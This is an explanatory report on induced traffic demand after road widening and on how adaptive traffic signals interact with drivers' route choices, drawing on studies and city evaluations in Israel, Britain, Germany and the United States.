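Traffic responses to new capacity vary between roads. *Applying Induced Travel Study in Urban Areas in Tennessee* (Antipova, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared traffic on 87 road projects over the ten years before and after construction. Traffic increased most on fast urban arterials and little or not at all on slower ones. Some rural roads became busier despite low speed limits, perhaps because the improvements made new destinations easier to reach. Such comparisons cannot separate induced demand from general growth or from traffic diverted from nearby roads, but they suggest that one elasticity won't fit every project.

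### New cars in Israeli cities

Amedi's study explains some of this variation. It covers 2,568 Israeli neighborhoods from 2015 to 2019 and uses administrative records that link people to their cars and to odometer readings from annual inspections. For each neighborhood, Amedi compared the change in residents' driving with the change in road capacity (in lane-kilometers) within ten kilometers.

In urban neighborhoods, ρ was about 0.75, compared with about 0.12 elsewhere, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Urban roads had more than three times as much traffic relative to their capacity as roads elsewhere, so new lanes there could save drivers more time. City residents also owned fewer cars, which left more room for ownership to grow. In the centers of Israel's largest metropolitan areas, including Tel Aviv and Jerusalem, the estimate was above 1.

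Three quarters of the urban effect came from residents owning more cars. For each one percent of added capacity, the number of cars rose by 0.57 percent and the distance driven per car by 0.18 percent. Amedi found no significant increase in driving among households that already had a car and did not move or change how many cars they owned. The strongest response came from young families on low to middle incomes who already had one car and bought a second.

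Israel did not choose where to build roads at random, so the result depends on how well Amedi accounted for other causes of traffic growth. The urban estimate was 1.00 without controls, 0.47 with the first set of controls, and about 0.75 once Amedi also included changes in population and employment. If unmeasured factors mattered as much as all the measured ones, it would be about 0.66. The estimate also leaves out trucks, which responded more strongly than other traffic in Duranton and Turner's data, so total traffic may have responded more.

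### Widening a full road by 10 percent

Suppose a trip along a road takes 20 minutes when the road is empty. Under the standard delay formula, it takes 23 minutes when the road is at capacity. An agency then adds 10 percent to the capacity. If the number of cars stays the same, the ratio of flow to capacity falls to 1/1.1, and the trip takes

20 × [1 + 0.15 × (1/1.1)⁴] = 22.05 minutes.

A planner who assumed fixed demand would therefore forecast a saving of 57 seconds. If traffic instead responds with an elasticity of ρ, the flow is multiplied by 1.1^ρ, which gives the following results.

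| ρ | Increase in traffic | Trip time (minutes) | Change in trip time | Share of forecast saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22.05 | 57 seconds shorter | 100% |
| 0.12 | 1.2% | 22.14 | 51 seconds shorter | 90% |
| 0.75 | 7.4% | 22.73 | 16 seconds shorter | 29% |
| 1 | 10% | 23.00 | none | 0% |
| 1.3 | 13.2% | 23.36 | 22 seconds longer | none |

With the urban Israeli elasticity, drivers get 29 percent of the saving that the fixed-demand forecast predicted, and with an elasticity of 1 they get none of it.

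Drivers get 29 percent of the predicted saving however crowded the road was at the start, but the size of the error in minutes depends heavily on congestion. When traffic on the same road is at twice the road's capacity, the trip takes 68 minutes. A fixed-demand forecast would then predict a saving of about 15 minutes, and drivers would get a little over four.

### Does ρ have to be below 1?

Alex Anas, an economist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, argued in a 2024 paper that new capacity must relieve congestion even after people respond to it. *Downs's Law Revisited* (Anas 2025), a presentation of that paper, assumes that travel time depends on the amount of traffic relative to the width of the road, so a wider road is faster for any given number of trips. It also assumes that people make more trips only if travel becomes quicker or cheaper. If the trip time returned to its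 old level, so would the number of trips, and those trips would no longer fill the wider road. Traffic must therefore settle at a point where people make more trips than before but each trip is quicker.

A short calculation shows what these premises imply. Let η be the percentage fall in trips when travel time rises by one percent, and let e be the percentage rise in travel time when traffic rises by one percent relative to capacity. Then

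ρ = ηe/(1 + ηe).

This is below 1 for any finite η and approaches 1 only when demand is so elastic that the slightest time saving attracts an enormous number of trips. Anas rules out such elastic demand by citing measured values of η, including 0.8 in Boston and 0.4 in Louisville from a 1978 study. Other researchers found values as much as ten times lower.

With η = 0.5, Anas calculates that one percent more capacity increases trips by about 0.66 percent and cuts the travel time of each by 1.35 percent. Those figures fit a road so overloaded that e is close to 4, the delay formula's maximum. On a road just at capacity, e is only 0.52, and the same η gives a ρ of about 0.2. For ρ to reach 0.75 on that road, η would have to be nearly 6. If Anas's premises are right, it is therefore hard to explain even the urban Israeli result by drivers simply making more trips in response to shorter travel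 times.

Faster roads may also attract new residents, who add more trips. Anas found in several models that this inflow never cancels the whole time saving. In one model, newcomers increase the supply of labor, which lowers wages and makes the area less attractive. People therefore stop moving in before travel times return to their old level.

Anas also objects that Duranton and Turner's regression contains no travel times. Vehicle-kilometers measure how much people use roads, and lane-kilometers are an imperfect measure of capacity. In some of Anas's models, widening a road reduces congestion on every route, while total driving rises or falls depending on whether the longer or the shorter route was widened. The lack of travel times is a real weakness in the evidence, but if traffic per lane stays the same, speeds can improve only if traffic is spread differently over roads or times of day.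 Amedi also cites two 2023 studies by Akbar and colleagues that measured speed and found that cities with more major roads were no faster in congested conditions, both in India and around the world.

In Anas's models, everyone has a car or owning one costs nothing. Amedi replies by supposing that a car has a fixed cost and that some households do without one. If these households are otherwise alike, owning and not owning must be equally attractive, or they would all make the same choice. A wider road makes driving quicker, which makes owning a car more attractive. More households then buy cars, and traffic grows until driving is as slow as before and the two choices are again equally attractive. Each owner drives as much as before, but there are more owners, so ρ is exactly 1.

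Once every household has a car, nobody is left to respond in this way, and ρ falls below 1, as Anas argues. Amedi therefore expects new roads to relieve congestion in many American cities today, where car ownership is nearly universal. The United States had 658 vehicles per 1,000 people in 1983, the first year of Duranton and Turner's data, and 913 in 2023. Nobody has repeated their study with recent data to test Amedi's prediction.

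Amedi assumes identical households, which produces the same extremely elastic demand that Anas considers unrealistic. Real households differ, and when Amedi allows for different incomes, ρ can be above or below 1. The model shows that Anas's limit isn't logically necessary, but not that ρ is 1 in any real city. The Israeli data support Amedi's emphasis on car purchases, though the strongest response was in purchases of a second car, and the basic model covers only the first.

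### Dutch and British highways

In 2023, Ossokina, Van Ommeren and Van Mourik studied the widening of intercity highways in the Netherlands. According to Amedi, they found that traffic on and around the widened roads increased considerably, but less than proportionally. Drivers saved time. Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner (2024), in *Highway traffic in Britain*, report that the benefits of these widenings covered 40 percent of the investment. Both sides of the dispute can find support in the Dutch case, since the new lanes reduced congestion but their measured benefits fell well short of the cost.

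For Britain, Garcia-López and colleagues estimated ρ at 1.84, using data on 218 commuting areas from 2001 to 2020. Their instrument combined the railways of 1870 with the growth of the highway network outside each area. Coverage, which may explain the high figure in Japan, probably doesn't explain this one, because Britain's highways became only about 2 percent longer between 2000 and 2020, and most construction added capacity to existing routes. The estimate doesn't control for population, but when the researchers instead tracked changes within each area, without the instrument, they still got 1.64.

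Garcia-López and colleagues nevertheless conclude that driving did not become more costly. They reason, following Anas, that new roads can slow traffic below its original speed only if they attract residents and jobs more than proportionally, meaning with an elasticity above 1. They estimated elasticities of about 0.7 for both population and employment.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Garcia-López and colleagues' estimate for traffic. An elasticity of 1.84 implies that 10 percent more capacity brings 19 percent more traffic, which makes each lane busier. On the road in the worked example, the trip would take 24.1 minutes instead of 23. Drivers might still have saved time if much of the new highway traffic came from smaller roads, which the study doesn't count, or appeared outside rush hour. Only data on travel times could settle this, and the study doesn't include any.

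### Who gains when the road fills up again

People who start using a widened road do so because the trip is worth more to them than the time and money it takes. Goodwin therefore argues that they always benefit, even though they slow down everyone else.

Economists use the rule of a half to estimate how much new drivers gain when a road gets faster. Those who almost found the trip worthwhile before gain nearly the whole time saving, while those who only just find it worthwhile now gain almost nothing. If new drivers are spread evenly between these extremes, their average gain is half the saving.

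Suppose that 2,000 cars an hour used the road in the worked example before it was widened, and that ρ is 0.75. About 148 more cars then arrive each hour. The original drivers save 16 seconds each, so the new ones gain an average of 8 seconds, or 20 minutes in total. But without the new drivers, each original driver would have saved 57 seconds, so the new traffic adds 41 seconds to each of their trips, or more than 22 hours in total.

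Goodwin describes the same comparison as a small triangle of benefit next to a larger rectangle of added delay. An official British committee found in 1994 that the delay was usually much larger than the benefit. The road is still an improvement in this example, because the original drivers keep about 9 hours of savings for each hour of traffic. Together, old and new drivers gain about 30 percent of what the fixed-demand forecast predicted, not counting construction costs, pollution or noise.

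The 1994 committee described a limiting case in which travel times return to their old level and nobody gains. It assumed a horizontal demand curve, meaning that every potential driver would begin to travel at exactly the same trip time. Goodwin, who was a member of the committee, now considers this a mistake because people always differ in their incomes and in how much they value a trip.

Even when congestion returns, new lanes can have benefits that trip times don't measure. Drivers who used to avoid rush hour can now travel when they prefer to. Amedi makes a similar point about the centers of Israeli cities, where new roads may slow existing car owners but still allow more people to drive. Congestion may also have returned because the city grew for unrelated reasons, and it might have been worse without the new lanes.

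New capacity can still leave people worse off overall. Amedi points out that where buses share lanes with cars, extra traffic also slows the buses, which gives their passengers a reason to buy cars and add to the congestion. Goodwin considers this kind of feedback between cars and public transport a more realistic explanation than a horizontal demand curve for how a road's benefits could disappear or even become negative.

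## Traffic signals that adapt to drivers who adapt to signals

A city can change a road's capacity by changing how long its traffic light stays green, without building anything. Extra green time, like an extra lane, makes a street faster and attracts drivers, many of them from other streets. An adaptive signal then measures the heavier traffic and may give the street even more green time, which attracts more drivers. Since the 1970s, transport researchers have studied where this loop ends and whether drivers are better off there.

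### Dividing the green time

A street's saturation flow, s, is the rate at which queued vehicles drive off while the light is green. If the light is green for a share g of the time, the street's capacity is gs. Its degree of saturation is its flow, f, divided by that capacity, or f/(gs).

The widely used policy of equal saturation, which goes back to work by F. V. Webster in 1958, divides green time so that every approach to a junction has the same ratio of traffic to capacity. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour arrive on a street that could carry 1,200 if its light stayed green, and 200 arrive on a cross street that could carry 1,000. Ignoring the seconds lost when the lights change, the policy gives the first street 71 percent of the green time and the second 29 percent, so both run at 70 percent of capacity. Huang, Viti and Tampère note in *Signal control strategies in day-to-day dynamic process*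 that the policy comes close to minimizing total delay at the junction.

Adaptive systems such as SCOOT, which many cities use, make such adjustments automatically. SCOOT detects vehicles, builds profiles of the arriving traffic, predicts queues and adjusts the green times, according to a report by the Transport and Road Research Laboratory (1981).

Waiting at lights adds to travel time, so when one street gets more green time, some drivers on parallel streets can shorten their trips by switching to it.

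### Set, settle, reset

Webster's method treats traffic flows as given. Richard Allsop was the first to emphasize, in 1974, that new timings change the flows, as Evers and Proost recount in *Optimizing Intersections* (2014). Researchers then studied an obvious remedy, which is to keep updating the signals as drivers respond. Smith and van Vuren (1993), in *Traffic Equilibrium with Responsive Traffic Control*, describe the procedure as an idealized series of days:

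1. Hold the signals fixed until drivers settle into a user equilibrium.
2. Hold the flows fixed and reset the signals for them.
3. Hold the new timings fixed until drivers settle again, then reset the signals again, and so on.

Let F(g) be the flows that drivers settle into under timings g, and let G(f) be the timings that the signal policy sets for flows f. The procedure stops when

f = F(g) and g = G(f).

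Such timings and flows are mutually consistent because no driver can save time by changing route and the policy leaves the timings unchanged. But total travel time may be high, and Smith and van Vuren make clear that their procedure is not designed to minimize it.

Repeatedly re-optimizing signals as drivers change routes can even make travel time worse. *The re-distributional Effects of an area Traffic Control Policy* (Maher and Akçelik, 1975) showed that this can gradually degrade a network's performance. *A note on traffic assignment and signal timings in a signal-controlled road network* (Dickson, 1981) gave a simple example in which the total cost of travel rises as the procedure runs.

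### How each improvement can make trips longer

*Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks* (Smith, 2009) describes a network in which drivers choose between a short, narrow road and a longer road that is twice as wide. The two roads meet at a traffic light. Suppose the narrow road has a saturation flow of 20 vehicles a minute and the wide one 40, and that the wide road takes one minute longer when both are empty. Each minute, 19.5 drivers make the trip. The average wait at the light, in minutes, is 1/(gs − f), where g is the road's share of green time, s is its saturation flow and f is the flow of traffic on it.

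At first each road gets half the green time. Drivers' route choices settle with 9.1 drivers a minute on the narrow road, and every trip takes 66 seconds longer than it would on an empty narrow road with no wait at the signal. An engineer then resets the signal to minimize total delay for the current flows, lets drivers settle again and repeats the process.

| Reset | Green share of narrow road | Average loss if nobody reroutes | Drivers per minute on narrow road after rerouting | Average loss after rerouting |
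|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | – | 9.1 | 66 seconds |
| 1 | 62% | 47 seconds | 11.5 | 68 seconds |
| 2 | 72% | 45 seconds | 13.5 | 71 seconds |
| 3 | 79% | 44 seconds | 15.1 | 76 seconds |
| 4 | 85% | 46 seconds | 16.3 | 82 seconds |
| 5 | 89% | 51 seconds | 17.2 | 91 seconds |

Each reset would save the average driver at least 19 seconds if nobody changed route. But the extra green time attracts drivers to the narrow road, and everyone then loses more time than before the reset. The loss peaks at almost three minutes. After the eleventh reset, the narrow road has all the traffic and all the green time, and everyone loses two minutes.

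The process favors the narrow road because it is shorter. Drivers accept a longer wait there, so as long as both roads are in use, the narrow road has the longer wait. A policy that minimizes delay for current flows responds by giving that road more green time.

If the city had instead given the wide road all the green time, each driver would have lost only 63 seconds. That outcome is also mutually consistent, because a signal set to minimize delay gives no green time to an empty road, and drivers can't use a road whose light is always red.

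### Different starts, different endings

Charlesworth (1977), in *Mutually consistent traffic assignment and signal timings for a signal-controlled road network*, found the same kind of dependence on the starting point. The procedure reached a mutually consistent solution, but two different starting traffic patterns led to two quite distinct solutions.

This can happen even if the two roads are identical. Under equal saturation, a road with 60 percent of the drivers then gets 60 percent of the green time. The extra traffic slows the drive along the busier road, but in Smith's model the extra green time makes the wait at its light shorter than on the other road. If the difference in waiting time is larger, the busier road attracts still more drivers. Smith shows that traffic returns to an even split after a small disturbance only if the total flow is below

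s − 4B/(As),

where A is the driving time added by each extra vehicle per minute and B is a constant in the formula for the wait.

*Route choice and traffic signal control* (Liu and Smith, 2015) simulated such a network with s = 30 vehicles a minute, B = 0.5 and, in one case, A = 0.006. With these values, the limit is 18.9 vehicles a minute. At 15 a minute, the formulas imply that traffic returns to an even split unless one road starts with more than about 75 percent of the drivers, in which case that road eventually gets all of them. At 20 a minute, even a slight imbalance grows until one road is empty, and traffic can stay on the other road after demand falls.

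Smith and van Vuren found conditions that guarantee the alternating procedure will converge. Whether a signal policy meets these conditions also depends on the delay formula. A policy that minimizes delay for the observed traffic meets them under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, adapted for green time. Traditional policies are far from meeting them under Webster's formula, which gives much steeper delays near capacity.

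### How the traffic terms match those of machine learning

The alternating procedure closely resembles repeated retraining, with green times in place of model parameters.

| Performative prediction | Signals and route choice |
|---|---|
| Model parameters, θ | Green times, g |
| Distribution map, D(θ) | Flows after drivers settle, F(g) |
| Loss on current data | Total delay at current flows |
| Repeated retraining | Setting signals, letting drivers settle and resetting |
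| Performatively stable | Mutually consistent |
| Performatively optimal | Having the lowest total travel time after drivers respond |

The match is inexact because these signals minimize delay rather than prediction error. A predictor can reduce its loss by making people more predictable, as the video platform did in the click example, but making traffic more predictable doesn't in itself reduce delay. The retraining theorem also doesn't apply directly, because delay grows without limit as traffic approaches capacity, which violates the theorem's smoothness condition.

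Mutual consistency also depends on the signal policy, so replacing the policy can change which patterns are consistent even if the roads and drivers stay the same. A policy such as equal saturation need not exactly minimize any loss, so timings consistent with it may not give the lowest delay even for the current flows.

Drivers also adjust gradually, which the distribution map leaves out. In Liu and Smith's model, the number of drivers who leave a slower route each day is proportional to its traffic and to the time they could save. Green time shifts gradually in a similar way.

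Adaptive signals can stabilize traffic as well as destabilize it, and whether traffic settles can depend on the speed of adjustment. Huang and colleagues simulated drivers who reacted strongly to differences in travel time. Under one fixed signal plan, traffic still hadn't settled after 50 days. It did settle when the signals responded every day, and faster updates made it settle sooner. Traffic also settled when the fixed plan was changed on day 15.

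Traffic control can also be anticipatory, as in a leader–follower model, or Stackelberg game, where the city sets signal timings according to how it expects drivers to respond. Evers and Proost use such a model to study a junction where two routes meet and only one of them can become congested. They find that keeping both routes in use is never optimal without a toll. For instance, if a tram line crosses a congested road that serves the same trip, the city should close one or the other. This result assumes that travelers would use either route and care only about the cost of the trip.

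Finding the best timings for a whole network is much harder. Smith wrote in 2009 that no automatic method could yet reliably find a change in signal settings that was certain to help once drivers responded. He suggested aiming instead for maximum capacity, which a simple policy at each junction might achieve.

### The P0 policy

Smith (1979), in *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example*, showed that Webster's method could severely reduce a network's capacity. The example suggested a different policy, which he called P0. It uses the pressure on each stage of the signal, a stage being a group of approaches that get a green light together. The pressure is

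the sum of (saturation flow × average delay) over the approaches in the stage.

The signal shifts green time toward the stage with the higher pressure until the pressures are equal. For two roads with delays d₁ and d₂, this means

s₁d₁ = s₂d₂.

If one road has twice the saturation flow of the other, its drivers therefore wait half as long under P0. Equal saturation gives green time to the roads that drivers already use, while P0 keeps delays shorter on roads that could carry more traffic, even if few drivers use them yet.

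In the worked example, drivers use both roads only if the wait on the narrow road is one minute longer than on the wide road. P0 also makes the narrow road's wait twice as long, so the waits must be two minutes on the narrow road and one minute on the wide road. The table compares the loss per driver under P0 and under the usual policy, which here can be either equal saturation or minimizing delay. In both cases, traffic is light at first and everyone uses the narrow road.

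| Drivers per minute | Usual policy | P0 | Best timings after drivers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 seconds | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 18 | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 19.5 | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 30 | Growing queue | 120 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 38 | Growing queue | 120 seconds | 90 seconds |

In light traffic, P0 doubles the loss because it reserves green time for the empty wide road. But that green time lets drivers switch to the wide road as demand grows. Under P0, at 30 drivers a minute, 8 use the narrow road and 22 use the wide one. The usual policy never gives the wide road any green time because nobody is using it, so it can serve at most 20 drivers a minute, while P0 can serve almost 40.

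P0 is still far from optimal at these demand levels. The best timings would give the narrow road all the green time at demands up to about 19 drivers a minute, and the wide road all of it at higher demands. A city would need to know the demand and predict how drivers would respond to find these timings, whereas P0 uses only the delays and saturation flows at the junction.

### A smaller trade-off in a two-route example

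Huang and colleagues compared P0 with equal saturation in another two-route network. Route 1 takes 2.4 minutes when empty and has a saturation flow of 1,200 vehicles an hour, while route 2 takes 1.8 minutes and has a saturation flow of 800. Drivers favor the faster route but don't all choose it. With a demand of 1,000 vehicles an hour, the simulation gave these results.

| | Equal saturation | P0 |
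|---|---|---|
| Green share of route 1 | 49% | 59% |
| Vehicles per hour on route 1 | 532 | 535 |
| Vehicles per hour on route 2 | 468 | 465 |
| Total delay (vehicle-hours) | 46 | 47 |
| Capacity (vehicles per hour) | 994 | 1,036 |

P0 adds about four seconds to each driver's trip but raises capacity by 42 vehicles an hour. The extra capacity matters because capacity under equal saturation is slightly below demand, so a queue would grow for as long as demand stayed at that level. The delay formula allows flows to exceed capacity, so the delay figures don't fully reflect the delay such a queue would cause.

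Rerouting adds little capacity in this example. Only three more drivers an hour choose route 1, and nearly all the gain comes from giving more green time to the road with the higher saturation flow. Huang and colleagues also tested a demand of 2,000 vehicles an hour and found slightly more delay under P0, with 186 vehicle-hours against 182, but neither policy could serve much more than half of that demand.

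### A junction with no equilibrium

Some newer signal policies base pressure on queue length instead of delay. The idea came from radio networks in which only certain transmitters can operate at once. *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability* (Smith, Liu and Mounce, 2015) points out that almost all research on these policies ignores how drivers choose their routes. The paper adapts two of the policies, one by Varaiya and one by Le and colleagues, to a junction where drivers choose among four routes.

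Route 1 is the quickest when the roads are empty and has a saturation flow of two vehicles a second. It has its own green stage. Routes 2, 3 and 4 have saturation flows of one vehicle a second each and share a stage, which can be green for at most 4/7 of the time. The junction's maximum capacity is therefore

2 × 3/7 + 3 × 4/7 = 18/7,

or about 2.57 vehicles a second.

At a demand of 2.3 vehicles a second, route 1 could not serve everyone even if its light were always green, so some drivers must use the other routes. They will do so only if the wait on route 1, b₁, is longer than the waits on the others. In a steady state, a queue's length is the wait multiplied by the rate at which vehicles leave, so the queue on route 1 is 2g₁b₁ long. Varaiya's policy multiplies this by the saturation flow, which gives a pressure of 4g₁b₁. The pressure on each other route is below g₂b₁, so their total is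 below 3g₂b₁. That total could match the pressure on route 1 only if g₂ were more than 4/3 of g₁, which the limit on green time rules out.

The signal therefore keeps shifting green time to route 1, but when demand exceeds 2 vehicles a second, the queue grows without limit even if route 1 always has a green light. Under this policy, the junction has no equilibrium for any demand between 2 and 18/7 vehicles a second, roughly the top fifth of its capacity. Under the policy adapted from Le and colleagues, it has none for demand between 2.5 and 18/7.

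P0 has an equilibrium because it multiplies saturation flow by the wait instead of the queue length. The pressure on route 1 is 2b₁, and the shorter waits on the other three routes can add up to the same amount. At a demand of 2.5 vehicles a second, each stage is green half the time. Route 1 carries one vehicle a second, and the other three routes carry half a vehicle each.

Smith and colleagues chose the limit on green time to keep the counterexample simple, though they note that a city might set one to protect quiet streets. The example proves that such a failure is possible but doesn't show how often it would happen in real networks.

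### What P0's guarantees assume

Smith and colleagues also proved two results about P0 for networks of any layout. In their model, drivers switch only to routes that were quicker the day before, and signals shift green time only to stages that had higher pressure. If the initial flows and timings are within capacity, these changes never push the network beyond capacity. Under a slightly stronger condition on delays and a particular adjustment process, traffic and signals also converge to a set of mutually consistent patterns.

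Both results assume that total demand is steady, fixed and within the network's capacity, and that no time is lost when the lights change. They also assume that the delay at a light depends only on its spare capacity, gs − f, and grows without limit as spare capacity approaches zero. Liu and Smith proved a similar result and note that their model leaves out queues long enough to block the junction behind them.

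Changing the delay formula can produce several stable outcomes even under P0. Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues (2025), in *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices*, studied a short road and a longer one with twice the saturation flow. With Webster's formula and moderate demand, traffic could settle with everyone on the short road or with drivers on both, and total travel time was higher when drivers used both. The Bureau of Public Roads formula gave a single outcome with its default values but several with values that planners often use in Japan.

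If there are several stable outcomes, which one occurs can depend on whether demand is rising or falling. In Satsukawa and colleagues' simulations, drivers stay on the short road as the peak approaches until it becomes too congested, then many switch to the longer one. After the peak, these drivers keep the pressure on the longer road high, so it keeps its green time and they keep using it. Everyone would be better off if they returned to the short road, but they don't until demand falls further. Satsukawa and colleagues suggest that cities could direct drivers back to the short road or modify the policy for this period.

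Satsukawa and colleagues also review work on other conditions that P0's guarantees don't cover. If queues take up road space, P0 may have no equilibrium, although a modified version can have one for any demand within capacity. If demand exceeds capacity, the original policy may reduce the number of vehicles that get through.

The assumption of fixed demand conflicts with the evidence on road widening. If drivers respond to capacity gained through better signals as they do to new lanes, extra trips will offset part of the time that P0 would otherwise save.

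## What cities measured after installing adaptive signals and adopting navigation apps

Adaptive signals can save drivers a lot of time at first, but less once drivers have changed their routes. Evaluators must decide how long to wait before measuring and which streets to include. Cities can seldom test more than one combination of these choices, but researchers can compare several in a simulation.

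### A simulation of Cottbus

*Effects of user adaption on traffic-responsive signal control in agent-based transport simulations* (Thunig and Nagel, 2019) models the German city of Cottbus and the surrounding county. The simulation has 22 traffic lights, all in the inner city, and about 33,300 commuters who drive to work in the morning and home in the evening. In each round, every commuter drives a planned route and the program scores the result. A tenth of the commuters then try a new route, while the others choose among routes they already know, favoring those that scored well. After many rounds the scores stop changing, and traffic is close to a user equilibrium.

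Thunig and Nagel first let traffic settle under fixed signal timings, then replaced them with one of two responsive systems. One, Sylvia, cuts each green light to five seconds and extends it only if cars are approaching. The other, Lämmer, has no underlying plan and uses local sensors to choose which light turns green next. The first round after the change shows the effect on drivers who keep their old routes, and the thousandth shows it after they have adapted.

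In the first round, both systems greatly reduced travel time in the inner city. By the last round, nearly all of that saving had disappeared because more drivers were passing through, but the saving across the whole network had grown.

| Daily total after drivers rerouted | Change from fixed timings |
|---|---|
| Trips using inner-city streets | About 1,500 more |
| Distance driven in the inner city | About 4,000 km more |
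| Travel time in the inner city | 104 hours less (Lämmer), 10 hours less (Sylvia) |
| Distance driven on the whole network | About 11,000 km less |
| Travel time on the whole network | About 650 hours less |

Drivers had left the bypass roads for more direct routes through the center. They waited longer than in the first round, but the average trip was 170 meters shorter and the bypasses were less congested. With two trips per commuter, the time saving is about 35 seconds a trip.

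Measuring the whole county would show a large benefit from the new signals, mostly outside the area where they were installed, while measuring only the inner city would show almost none. Residents of the center might consider the project a failure, because their streets became noisier and average delay rose at most of their junctions.

Thunig and Nagel call the added inner-city trips induced traffic. The same commuters make the same number of trips and drive fewer kilometers overall, so this differs from the induced demand associated with road widening. The simulation lets commuters change only their route. Thunig and Nagel expect that the response could be stronger if commuters could also change their departure time or switch between driving and other ways of traveling.

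They also repeated the simulation with more and less road capacity. With less capacity, fewer drivers diverted into the center, because congestion made it unattractive regardless of the signals. But the responsive signals saved more time across the whole network, about 1,300 hours at the lowest capacity compared with 430 at the highest. The amount of diversion alone therefore doesn't show how much the signals help or whether they were worth the investment.

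The choice of boundary also affects how much a city should be willing to pay for responsive signals. Thunig and Nagel estimate that the signals would cost 3 to 9 million euros and save about 0.2 million hours a year. A set of proposed bypass roads would cost about 35 million euros and is predicted to save 0.3 million hours. The signals look like better value when the city counts time saved across the whole network, but they hardly seem worth buying for the time saved in the inner city alone.

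### Champaign turns its signals off and on

The Illinois Department of Transportation installed an adaptive system called SynchroGreen at six junctions on Neil Street in Champaign in early 2015. Benekohal, Jeon and colleagues (2019) assessed it twice in *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology*. They first compared traffic in 2015 with traffic under the old timings in 2013. For the second assessment, the department turned the system off in February and March 2017 and on again in April. The researchers rated each lane group (lanes at a junction that they analyzed together) by combining its changes in traffic volume, delay and queue length.

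| Comparison | Lane groups | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (old timings) with 2015 (adaptive) | 83 | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Early 2017 (adaptive off) with April 2017 (adaptive on) | 56 | 5% | 32% | 63% |

The traffic counts give little support to the idea that the benefit turned into a loss within two years because faster traffic gradually attracted more drivers to Neil Street. In a companion volume with the same title, Benekohal, Garshasebi and colleagues (2019) report that in April 2017 traffic was heavier in only 7 percent of lane groups, unchanged in 72 percent and lighter in 21 percent, but delay increased in 56 percent of lane groups. Nineteen lane groups did worse in the 2017 test but not in 2015, and the researchers could attribute only one of these changes to heavier traffic.

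The system had more basic faults, miscounting cars and giving green time to the wrong streets. During the evening peak, 40 to 62 percent of signal cycles on Kirby Avenue, a cross street, were too short to clear the queue, even though Neil Street had green time to spare. This also happened when a concert brought heavy traffic to the cross street. Trips in the busier direction along Neil Street took 45 seconds longer in the morning and 52 seconds longer in the evening than with the system off. For 15 of the 35 lane groups that got worse, the researchers found no reasonable explanation.

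The old timings were also hard to beat, because they were already close to the best a conventional coordinated system could achieve. The department shut SynchroGreen down on May 5, 2017, mainly because it was unsure how it would maintain the system and how the signals would perform if part of it failed. Under SynchroGreen, fatal and injury crashes between vehicles had fallen by about a third at four-way junctions, although the drop was not statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. Benekohal and colleagues suggest that slower traffic may have contributed.

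The counts cannot rule out a slower response by drivers. By February 2017, the adaptive signals had been running for about two years, and a few weeks of the old timings may not have changed drivers' habits. If some drivers had switched to or away from Neil Street since 2015, the shift would affect both the February and April counts, so comparing them would not reveal it. The cameras also covered only the junctions along the corridor, so they could not record traffic on parallel streets.

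### Three months in Pittsburgh

Surtrac, a system developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives each junction its own planner. As often as once a second, the planner schedules green time for the approaching cars and sends neighboring junctions a forecast of the cars it will release toward them. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), in *SURTRAC*, tested it at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighborhood. (This is Stephen Smith, a roboticist, and not the Smith who devised the P0 signal policy.)

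The team drove the 12 busiest routes through the area repeatedly at four times of day, in March 2012 under the old signals and in June under Surtrac. Average travel time fell by 26 percent and waiting time by 41 percent. The gain was largest at midday, when travel time fell by 33 percent. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the old signals, which had no coordinated plan at midday and handled the heavy traffic poorly. In each of the other three periods, performance improved on only eight of the 12 routes.

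Traffic was about 5 percent heavier in June, which the team considers little difference. The increase might be due to the season, the redevelopment that was already bringing more cars to East Liberty, or drivers attracted by the faster signals. The study had no similar area with unchanged signals, so it cannot separate these causes.

Even if drivers responded to such a project by making more trips, the increase would be hard to detect. Suppose the signals cut a 20-minute trip by one minute, or 5 percent. In his road-widening example, Anas used a figure of 0.5 percent more trips for each 1 percent fall in travel time. At that rate, traffic would rise by about 2.5 percent, only half the difference the team found between March and June.

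Smith and colleagues also projected that Surtrac would reduce emissions by 588 tonnes a year, based on average traffic of 29,940 vehicles a day. This assumes that faster streets attract no additional drivers. Emissions fell by 21 percent, so if emissions per vehicle stayed at their new level, traffic would have to grow by about 27 percent to cancel the saving. Less growth would be enough if the added cars slowed everyone down, but an increase of a few percent would probably erase only a small part of it.

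Pittsburgh has since extended the system to eight main corridors, according to Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022). Faster signals along a whole corridor give drivers from farther away a reason to change their route. A test of nine junctions over three months provides little evidence of how many drivers will do so.

### Google recommends new timings

Google's Project Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to model traffic and recommend changes to existing traffic light timings, which city engineers can then make. If the engineers adopt new recommendations whenever traffic patterns change, they in effect repeat the cycle of resets that made everyone's trip longer in Smith's two-road example. Whether this could lengthen trips in a real city depends on which other routes drivers have and how strongly they respond to the new timings.

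Boston has used the recommendations at 114 junctions, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. The traffic-data company INRIX found an average of 13.5 percent less delay and 20 percent fewer unnecessary stops at the newly retimed junctions. The announcement doesn't give traffic volumes or say how long after the changes INRIX measured. We therefore can't tell from these results whether drivers didn't respond to the changes, had already responded in ways that reduced the benefit, or had yet to respond.

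Google (2025) says the program could reduce stops by up to 30 percent and emissions at junctions by up to 10 percent. Boston's average reduction in stops was well below 30 percent. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that Google's results came from 70 junctions, most of which did not have adaptive signals. Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer, told the magazine that such figures depend on the baseline. His own tool reduced stops by as much as 30 percent in Birmingham, Michigan, a result he attributes to the town's outdated fixed timings.

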